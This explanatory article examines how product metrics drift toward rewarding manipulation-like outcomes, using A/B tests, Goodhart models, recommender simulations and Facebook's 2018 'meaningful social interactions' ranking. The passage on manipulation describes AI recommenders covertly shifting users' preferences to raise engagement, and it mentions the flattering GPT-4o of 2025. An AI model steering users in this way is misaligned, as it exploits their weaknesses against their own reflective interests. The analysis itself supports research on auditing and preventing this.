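# Metric drift in deployed products: how optimisation targets come to reward manipulation-like outcomes, and how audits detect it

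## What is a product metric, and what does it mean for one to drift?

A product metric is a number that a company computes from records of how people use its product, and uses to judge, select or train changes to that product. Examples include daily active users, minutes watched, comments per post and the share of chatbot answers that get a thumbs-up. Many product metrics measure engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. Companies usually count clicks as a stand-in for whether people will still want the product next year, which they can't measure yet.

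Metric drift is a change in how a metric relates to the outcome it was chosen to represent, while its definition stays the same. A count of comments might track conversation among friends in one year and quarrels among strangers a few years later, even though the counting method hasn't changed. If the company keeps optimising for comments, it will then encourage quarrels. Drift matters mainly because it can lead a company to reward outrage, flattery or compulsive use without anyone having chosen to. The best-known cases are Facebook's feed after 2018 and ChatGPT in 2025.

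### Where a metric acts

Managers and investors see a metric as a reported figure. According to Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Meta told investors that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in the third quarter of 2026, up 3% from a year earlier. Cunningham (2023) points out in *Ranking by Engagement* that most listed platforms publish only one non-financial number in their quarterly earnings, a count of active users. Pay can depend on the same count. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), the language-learning company Duolingo set aside $11.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 for a company-wide bonus tied to growth in daily active users.

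Product teams use a metric to decide whether to launch a change. They show the change to a random group of users and compare the group's numbers with everyone else's. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, puts the number of experiments at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for platforms with over ten million monthly users. Teams can't deliberate for long over each one, although the participants agreed that estimates from experiments are one of several inputs to a launch decision.

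Engineers also build metrics into software, as the objective on which they train a model or rank content. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, and models predict how the user will engage with each, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into one score:

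score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight X gives that action. In the 2023 release, the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). For example, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of any other action would score 0.27. It would rank above a post with a 40% chance of a like and no chance of any other action, which would score 0.20.

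Chatbot developers do something comparable when they turn people's approval of answers into a reward signal, a score used in training to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A flaw in a training objective is worse than one in a reported figure, which misleads the report's readers, because training then pushes the model towards responses that exploit the flaw.

### One A/B test, from assignment to launch

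An A/B test is a randomised experiment that gives different versions of a product to different users and compares their metrics. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, experimenters from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, opens with an A/B test from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by moving up the line of text below them. The idea sat in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer noticed how easy it was to code.

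The developer showed the new layout to some users, chosen at random, and the old one to others. In such tests, each user normally stays in the same group on every visit. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the layout, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the layout or from chance. Bing logged what users did, including ad clicks and the revenue from them. Analysts compute each metric per user, average it within each group, and check whether the gap between the groups is larger than chance would plausibly produce, commonly at a 95% confidence level.

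Within hours an automatic alert flagged the revenue as too high. Such alerts usually mean a bug, but the 12% gain was real and worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Revenue alone could not show that the change was an improvement, since filling the page with advertisements would raise it too. Bing used an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure of a test's success that weighed revenue against signs of user experience such as sessions per user. Those signs had not significantly worsened, and repeat runs over a long period confirmed the gain. A guardrail metric is a second metric that a change must not worsen, whatever its effect on the main one.

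Few tests are this easy to interpret, partly because experiments are usually much shorter than the period of interest. Sigerson and colleagues describe the typical problem as predicting how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect daily active users over six months, using seven days of data on clicks, likes and comments. They cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

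Noise is the other reason. A subscription service can see at the end of a test whether members have stayed, but most changes move that number too little to detect, as Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains from work at Netflix. A standard formula gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 2ω(z + 0.84)² / τ²

Here τ is the size of the effect, ω is the variance of the outcome between users, z is the threshold for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 90% of members renew each month and a change would raise that by a tenth of a percentage point, then ω is 0.09, z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and each group needs about 1.1 million people. An effect half that size would require 4.4 million people per group. Viewing time usually responds more strongly relative to its noise, so a test that measures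 it needs far fewer people.

Because some outcomes are slow or hard to measure, product teams use a proxy metric, which is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for scoring proxies, considers a proxy reliable if, across past experiments, treatment effects on the proxy correlate with the long-term effects, the proxy leads to the same launch decision as the long-term metric in most cases, and both conditions hold for every segment of users. This definition concerns the effects of changes, so it is stricter than asking whether heavy clickers also tend to be loyal customers.

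### Drift and the faults that resemble it

A drifted metric was once reliable in this sense and no longer is. A participant in a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues gave an example. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised engagement at seven days also raised it at sixty. A team then tries to raise seven-day engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The metric rises and its definition stays the same, but the old correlation came from other kinds of change, so the rise is no longer a reason to expect higher engagement at sixty days. Besides gaming of this sort, changes in users and content can also cause drift.

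Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is too strong if taken literally, and the law is more useful as a warning about where to look for problems than as a prediction about every target. The workshop participants largely agreed that a change that improves a metric in the short run seldom harms it in the long run, and that the exceptions cluster in particular areas, such as changes to signals of content quality.

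Other faults can look like drift on a dashboard. Some metrics were wrong from the start. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note in their textbook that Microsoft Office 365 users who see more error messages cancel less often, because heavy users both encounter more errors and stay longer. A team that used error messages as a proxy for loyalty would have no drift to discover, since causing more errors never made users more loyal. Another fault is a logging error. If software records each sale twice, the revenue figure no longer matches its definition, and the code needs fixing.

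Companies also change definitions on purpose, on dates they can identify. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reports that the ranking weights X published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. With the like weight held at 0.5, this change reverses the order of the two invented posts, and the reply post now scores 0.10 against the other's 0.20. YouTube made a larger change of this kind in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks and began maximising watch time, as Cunningham recounts.

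Drift leaves no such record, so to see it a company has to measure the outcome separately, for instance with a long-run holdout, a random group of users kept off a change for months or years. It also has to have done this early, because without evidence that the metric once tracked the outcome, nobody can tell drift from a metric that was badly chosen at the outset.

### The Bing search bug

A metric can improve while the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a 2012 paper by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set share of queries and revenue per search as two of their top long-term goals. If Bing had based its launch decision on either short-term metric, it would have shipped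 the bug.

The explanation is simple once stated. People who did not find what they wanted searched again. The advertisements had not got better, but they looked more relevant beside bad results, so people clicked on them more. To find a sounder measure, the researchers broke the monthly query count into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot be used to test a change. Queries per session is ambiguous because it can rise when people are struggling and fall when they have given up. The researchers concluded that sessions per user is the metric to increase, because satisfied users come back more often.

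Suppose a typical user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. If bad results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22 and the product seems to have improved by 10%. If the same user later starts using a competitor and has only eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6. A two-week test can easily detect the increase but end before the decline.

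Kohavi and colleagues inferred that later loss in their 2012 paper, comparing the bug to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers leave. Direct evidence came the next year, in a study that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Bing deliberately degraded its results, and users put more effort into refining their queries but gradually came back less often.

The bug was not strictly a case of drift, because the researchers' analysis implies that a raw query count had always been a poor test for search experiments. But the bug does show that the meaning of a rise in a metric depends on what caused it. A search engine's query count rises when people have more to look up, which is a good sign, but also when they cannot find anything, which is a bad one. A metric can therefore serve well for years and then fail, with no change to its formula, once a different kind of change starts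 to move it.

### Manipulation-like outcomes

Bing's users could see that the results were bad. The problem is harder when a metric rises because the product influences people in ways they do not notice or cannot easily resist. A manipulation-like outcome is influence that works through users' weaknesses or without their awareness, and that they would reject on reflection, whether or not anyone intended it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews competing definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

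A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. You can check for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's action, through the user's mood, beliefs or habits, to the reward, then the system can raise its reward by changing the user.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to describe a system, without implying anything about minds. A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Whether a company's staff meant to manipulate anyone is a separate question, and an outcome can be manipulation-like without either kind of intent.

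Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably requires covertness, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) is more cautious about tying manipulation closely to covertness, which seems right for consumer products. Someone who knows that autoplay keeps them up past midnight, resents it and watches anyway fits neither description well. The phrase "users' weaknesses" is meant to cover such a person.

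Harm is the most contested of the four. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Applying this to a ranked feed requires choosing an alternative, which might be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all. People also disagree about which shifts in belief count as damage. Another approach is to ask users what they would reject on reflection, which leaves the judgement to them. Carroll and colleagues suggest questions such as how much time a person would want to spend on Facebook next month. This still requires value judgements, because a product may already have shaped the preferences that its users report.

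A system can have an incentive to manipulate users even when nobody intends it to. Suppose an engineer trains a video recommender to maximise watch time, hoping only to show people what they enjoy. Some viewers who are several hours into a long series keep watching because of the time they have already put in, which psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy. The metric counts those minutes the same as minutes watched out of interest. Suggestions that start people on such series therefore increase watch time, and training makes them more frequent. This can happen without the engineer thinking about sunk costs or the model having any concept of them.

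A company can get the same result without a learning algorithm by testing a hundred designs and keeping those with the highest watch time. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that even when models are simple and trained on short-term metrics, repeated retraining and tuning by staff may push the whole system toward long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits.

A system with an incentive to influence its users may still not do so. It may have too little data or capacity to find the kind of influence that would raise its metric, or too little power over users to raise it much that way. No recommender can addict a person with one suggestion, but a system that optimises over many steps has more opportunity to do so. Some platforms have considered optimising for longer-term metrics to reduce clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that this would also allow slower forms of manipulation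 that are harder to detect.

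## How can an unchanged metric start to reward influence that users would reject?

A metric can begin to reward manipulation-like outcomes simply because a team has used up its better ideas. A small model shows how. Suppose that each change a team might make adds some real value for users, v, and some exploitative pull, h, such as an alarming notification that brings people back against their own interest. Both raise the metric, but pull leaves the user worse off:

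M = v + h

U = v − h

M is the change's effect on the metric, and U is its effect on the user's interest. If v and h vary independently across the candidate changes, the correlation between M and U is:

corr(M, U) = (Var v − Var h) / (Var v + Var h)

While a product is new, ideas for improving it differ greatly in value. If the variance of v is 4 and the variance of h is 1, the correlation is 0.6, and choosing changes by the metric is a reasonable way to help users. A few years later, the team has fixed the slow pages and the poor search results, and its remaining ideas hardly differ in value, so the variance of v has fallen to 0.25. The available tricks vary as much as before, so the variance of h is still 1 and the correlation is now −0.6.

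Suppose v and h follow normal distributions centred on zero, and a team is deciding whether to launch a change that raises the metric by 2 points. In the early period, such a change contains on average 1.6 points of value and 0.4 of pull, so users gain 1.2. In the later period, the test shows the same 2-point rise, but it contains on average 0.4 points of value and 1.6 of pull, so users lose 1.2.

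The model ignores measurement noise. It also assumes that v and h are independent, and that a point of pull harms users exactly as much as it raises the metric. Dropping independence changes less than one might expect. If v and h have covariance c, the terms in c cancel in the numerator and survive only in the denominator:

corr(M, U) = (Var v − Var h) / √((Var v + Var h)² − 4c²)

If the correlation between v and h is 0.5 or −0.5, the results move from 0.6 and −0.6 to about 0.65 and −0.65. The sign still flips when Var h exceeds Var v. The correlation between v and h does change how much users gain per point on the metric. In the early period, they gain 0.6 per point if v and h are independent, 0.43 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 if it is −0.5.

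The assumption about equal harm matters more. If each point of pull did two points of harm, optimising the metric would start to make users worse off once Var v fell below 2 Var h + c. This would happen earlier than under equal harm, and earlier still if v and h were positively correlated.

### Why old experiments can mislead

Teams commonly choose a proxy by how closely its effects tracked those of the main business metric in past experiments, as Provenzano (2026) explains in *The Noise Is the Signal*, drawing on work at the online retailer Zalando. Chou's method for weighing a proxy against the main metric likewise treats every experiment as a draw from one distribution, which the team estimates from earlier tests. Drift is a change in that distribution. If half of a company's past experiments came from the early period in the example and half from the later one, the pooled correlation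 would be 0.36, and the metric would look sound even though optimising it was already working against users.

Noise can hide the reversal too. Experimenters estimate short-term and long-term effects on the same people, so a group that happens to contain keener users scores higher on both metrics. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) uses 96 comparisons at Netflix to show that this shared error inflates the correlation between the two effects. In the example, errors as large as the true effects and correlated at 0.8 would make a true correlation of −0.6 look like +0.1. Analysts can subtract an estimate of the shared error, but Provenzano found that the number of experiments needed for this to be worthwhile rises steeply with the noise in the main metric.

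Nobody knows how often such reversals happen. Participants at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that short-run gains seldom become long-run losses, but they were referring to business outcomes such as active users, and a person can stay an active user and still be worse off.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes two problems that appear in this model. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. It is unavoidable but fairly mild. If the difference is harmless noise, the goal still improves, but by less than the metric suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. A team whose past successes have left it with mostly bad options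 is in this position.

### Where exploitative pull comes from

The v and h model takes pull as given. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how pull could arise even on a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

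In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item there is a probability p, which they call moreishness, that the item has caught the user's impulse and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self still wants more with probability q after each item, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Write g for the average value of an item before that point, and W for the value of spending the time elsewhere. Then:

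average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (g − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When q = 0.8, g = 1.6, W = 1 and there is no moreishness (p = 0), the user views five items and gains 3. If p rises to 0.5, the user views six items but gains only 2. At p = 0.75, the user views eight items and gains nothing. Any further increase makes the gain negative, so the considered self stays away and engagement drops from eight items to none. Better content could also lengthen the session to six items. With p = 0 and q = 5/6, the user views six items and gains 3.6. A platform that sees only session lengths cannot distinguish this session from the six-item session at p = 0.5.

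The model can also produce drift. Suppose that moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that g rises by 0.8 for each unit of p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from five items to six and increases the gain from 3 to 4. As p rises further, the session keeps growing but the gain shrinks, reaching zero when the session is about eleven and a half items long. Engagement therefore rises with the gain at first and later rises as the gain falls, although neither the users nor the metric has changed.

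Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self as the judge of what is good for the user. They also assume that past viewing does not change later tastes, and that users correctly predict whether a visit will be worth it. The last assumption is doubtful for heavy users. People who underestimate how long they will stay may keep coming back well after they should have quit, and the company would see no drop in visits to warn it.

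The researchers suggest surveying users after sessions of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. A rise followed by a fall suggests content that is valuable but also very moreish.

### Creators and advertisers adapt

The correlation in the v and h model can also reverse because pull becomes more varied. If Var v stays at 4 while Var h grows from 1 to 16, the correlation again falls from 0.6 to −0.6. This can happen on any platform that ranks other people's content. Some creators notice that a misleading headline reaches more people than an accurate one. They gain an audience, their rivals copy them or lose viewers, and more of the content comes to use increasingly refined tricks. Advertisers have the same reason to adapt wherever predicted clicks help decide which advertisements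 appear.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. On social media, the best-known example is how publishers responded to Facebook's new ranking goal in 2018.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models the process as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Both raise engagement. Tricks do so with less effort but make the item worse for the user. Users skip anything that would leave them worse off than doing something else. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user would accept.

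For a fixed set of items, ranking by engagement gets as much engagement as possible. Once creators respond to it, it can yield less engagement than ranking by quality would, and it can leave users worse off than a random choice among acceptable items. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, quality and tricks also increase together, because a creator who adds tricks has to add quality to stop users leaving. They found the same positive correlation in Twitter data. A platform that deleted its trickiest content would therefore probably lose some of its highest-quality content.

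The game assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, but clickbait prevents this. Cunningham's model drops that assumption. In this model, honest publishers run the most engaging headlines that are true, while dishonest ones run the most engaging headlines they can think of. The most engaging headlines are therefore disproportionately false. Readers learn to be suspicious, but not perfectly. In equilibrium, the dull headlines are all true, and every headline above a certain level of interest has some chance of being false.

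### New users and new uses arrive

A metric can drift when the mix of users changes, even if every user and creator behaves as before. Suppose an extra comment is worth +1 to a product's early users, who mainly chat with friends, and −1 to newcomers, who mainly argue. The average extra comment is worth 0.8 if newcomers write 10% of them, but −0.2 if they write 60%.

New uses have a similar effect. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a program can run the program before rating the answer. If the same person starts asking about a quarrel with a friend, they can't test the answer this way, so their rating depends more on how the answer felt.

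Sometimes the cause is outside the product's design, as when a company launches in another country. But a product can also change its own user base. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. The paper distinguishes a change in who the users are from a change in what a given user clicks on. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers and keep the extreme ones. Its predictions of clicks then become more accurate, although nobody's views have changed.

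The researchers built a toy news service with both kinds of shift. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users grow more or less loyal depending on how well the top article suits them, and their interest in its topic always increases. Some recommenders learned in the ordinary way. Others had an extra layer of selection that ran 20 recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate.

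Over 20 trials, the extra selection produced accurate recommenders sooner. It also changed the user base and users' interests faster, and changed interests more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into the simulation, so its results can't be used to estimate how large they are on real platforms. The simulation does show that a layer of selection can exploit such shifts even when the recommender beneath it is trained only to get the current prediction right. A company's repeated A/B testing is a similar layer of selection.

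### The product changes what users prefer

Suppose a video service shows someone more political outrage than they would have chosen. They get used to it and click on it more often. Engineers retrain the recommender on those clicks, so it predicts a taste for outrage and shows the user more of it. Engagement rises at each step, but the product has partly created the preferences behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "causal Goodhart" for cases where acting on a system changes the relationship between metric and goal. Their example is a wind farm so large that it alters the wind speeds its designers relied on.

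*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees and followed a rule from economics in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient, given what they expect to see. The simulation also made users more predictable at two places on the circle, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving people there. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, and a third added a penalty for shifting preferences to the long-term goal.

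The researchers scored what users consumed against the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they began with, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
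| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from content that had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so a short planning horizon does not fully prevent the problem.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, and they say that real users may behave differently. Both baselines are also debatable, because people change their tastes for good reasons and a recommender that prevented such changes would be a poor one.

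A change in users' preferences is harder to detect than the conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In that model, the considered self's preferences stay the same, and a survey can detect regret. A user whose preferences have changed may regret nothing and report being satisfied.

### A stronger optimiser finds what weaker ones missed

Searching harder can make a metric favour options that harm users, even if the pool of options stays the same. Suppose that in the early period of the v and h model, where the correlation is 0.6, one candidate in 1,000 has a rare trick with a pull of 10. The correlation across all candidates only falls from 0.60 to 0.57. A team that tries ten candidates has a 1% chance of finding the trick and will usually pick a good idea. An automated system that tries 10,000 will find it about ten times. The best ordinary candidate will raise the metric by about 8.6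 and the best one with the trick by about 13, so the system will pick the one with the trick and users will lose about 7.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general result about metrics that equal the goal plus an independent discrepancy. They examine how strongly the metric correlates with the goal among only the highest-scoring options. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, this correlation fades to zero as the selection narrows, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that extreme values are more common, the correlation becomes negative.

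They suggest that when discrepancies are thick-tailed, a metric with an overall correlation of 0.9 may be unsafe for choosing anything narrower than the top 49% of options. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Their theorems do not apply directly to the v and h model, where the gap between M and U is not independent of U. But the rare trick causes trouble for the same reason, which is that an average over all options is a poor guide to the few that a powerful optimiser will pick.

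In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, too, the extra selection increased the shift in users only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. At lower accuracy, it reduced the shift. A company could test a weak recommender, find no problem, and then have one after upgrading the recommender without changing the metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about extremal Goodhart in general, that behaviour can change sharply as optimisation scales up, often with little or no warning.

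### Changes that tested well can combine badly

Users may welcome one more notification a day but find six more maddening. Suppose each of six changes adds 1 point of value and 1 point of pull, and the total harm to users is a quarter of the square of the total pull. On its own, each change raises the metric by 2 and users' interest by 0.75. Together, the six changes raise the metric by 12, but users get 6 points of value and 9 of harm, for a net loss of 3. Testing each change separately could miss this loss, even if the company measured users' interest directly.

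Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of extremal Goodhart that fits this case. A simple formula can work well over the observed range because the terms it omits are small there, but optimisation then moves the system to where those terms are large. In its early explanation, OpenAI also attributed the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 to changes that looked good individually but combined badly. The forecasting methods that Sigerson and colleagues collected would not catch this, because they cover the long-run effect of a single change, not the combined effect of, say, six months of changes to a recommender.

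### Telling the causes apart

In the v and h model, the correlation falls to −0.6 whether good ideas run out or tricks multiply, but the spread of test results differs. The variance of M falls from 5 to 1.25 if Var v shrinks to 0.25, and rises from 5 to 20 if Var h grows to 16. A company can check the spread in its own archive without measuring users' interest. The evidence is only suggestive, because results also bunch together when teams become more cautious.

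Firmer answers require a separate measure of users' interest and a comparison that holds the other causes fixed.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas have run out | Older and newer changes, with similar users and content | Newer changes differ less in value |
| Creators have adapted | Old and new content, ranked for the same users | The metric works on the old content only |
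| Users or uses have changed | Current data, reweighted to the old mix of users and tasks | The old relationship returns |
| The product has changed preferences | Similar users, randomly assigned to different rankings and followed over time | Their responses to the same content diverge |
| The optimiser has become stronger | Old and new models, run on the same requests | Only the new model's top choices are harmful |
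| Changes combine badly | The changes tested separately and together | Each passes alone and the set fails |

A study that follows users over time has to include those who leave, because otherwise a product that drives moderates away will look like one that makes them extreme.

Ranking can create a similar illusion in data about content. Critics of engagement ranking often point out that the most engaging posts people see tend to be of low quality. Cunningham warns that this pattern can appear even if engagement and quality are unrelated among all available posts. An algorithm that penalises low quality will show poor posts only if they are very engaging, but it may show good posts that are dull. Among the posts people see, the more engaging ones will then be worse on average. To tell whether the metric itself favours bad content, an analyst also needs data on the posts the algorithm did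 not show.

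## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by "meaningful social interactions"?

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking its News Feed, the scrolling page of posts that users see first, by a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). MSI is a weighted count of comments, reactions, reshares and similar acts. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied tens of thousands of internal documents, which her lawyers gave to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' reports on those documents, so it is detailed but selective.

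### Two reasons for the change

Facebook publicly justified the change as a way to improve users' wellbeing. In December 2017, *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), written by two Facebook researchers, examined whether time on social media is bad for people. *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (Morris, 2017) summarised their answer as being that passively consuming posts can harm people's mood, while interacting with close friends can improve their wellbeing. A month later, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to getting friends and family to interact. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall as a result.

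The other reason was that people were interacting less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on the leaked documents, describes a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, on top of a years-long fall in original posts. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never established why interaction had fallen, but suspected that professional video was part of the cause. The same remedy seemed to address both concerns. In a training video, one employee spoke of an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

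### The formula

According to an internal note described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook put the first version together in little more than a month. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Staff also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

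| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The points measured past interactions. To increase the total, the ranking system favoured posts that its models predicted would attract more interactions.

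Take two invented posts, and suppose that interactions between friends count in full. The first is a photo of a new puppy, which gets 40 likes, 4 "love" reactions and 2 significant comments:

40 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 30 = 120

The second is a jibe about immigration, which gets 10 likes, 10 "angry" reactions and 12 significant comments, most of them hostile:

10 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 12 × 30 = 420

Fewer people responded to the jibe, but it scored three and a half times as much. Even if every response had come from a stranger, the jibe would have scored 126 and still outscored the puppy post. The formula ignored tone, so a five-word insult scored as much as a five-word condolence.

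### What the company measured

The change worked by the company's business measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in tests from August 2018, time on the platform had fallen as predicted, the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly improved. That summer, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had dropped.

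An internal research note from November 2019 gives a more favourable account of 2018. According to Metz, it credits MSI with increases in social interactions, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The increase in News Feed time conflicts with the earlier tests unless people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook.

The results also varied by country. In April 2018 the company found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more recommended video. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar, told Metz that people in Myanmar used Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network, so a formula built around friendship suited them poorly. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing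 sessions".

### How publishers and parties adapted

In a launch post quoted in Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, warned publishers that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most distribution. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, based on 21 interviews at European newspapers and broadcasters, found that many were frustrated with Facebook but still concentrated their social media resources on it.

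In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that white people supposedly make, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. He wrote that staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

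Peretti had a motive to complain, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher looked into his complaint that November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher also examined 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a provocative story can attract both. Either way, a publisher looking for traffic has an incentive to post stories that draw angry comments.

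Political parties described a similar pressure. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on such attacks, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

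The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians have reason to blame a platform for their tone. Outside research gives partial support. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, used Meta's monthly data on views and shares of links from 2017 to 2019, broken down by users' political leaning. At the time of the update, engagement shifted from more reliable mainstream US outlets to less reliable ones. A measure of how likely shared links were to reach people with similar politics rose 117%. Shaw suggests that people share partisan news more readily when they expect their audience to approve. If so, favouring close contacts encouraged partisan sharing, even though it limited quarrels between strangers. Shaw also found more engagement with divisive articles, as scored by a language model, but advises more caution about that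 result.

Other evidence suggests that negative posts do not always get more engagement on Facebook. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) covers news organisations in six countries. Negative posts about politics drew about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments than other political posts. However, these were news posts rather than party messages, and a post can start an argument without negative wording, as BuzzFeed's list did.

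### Downstream MSI

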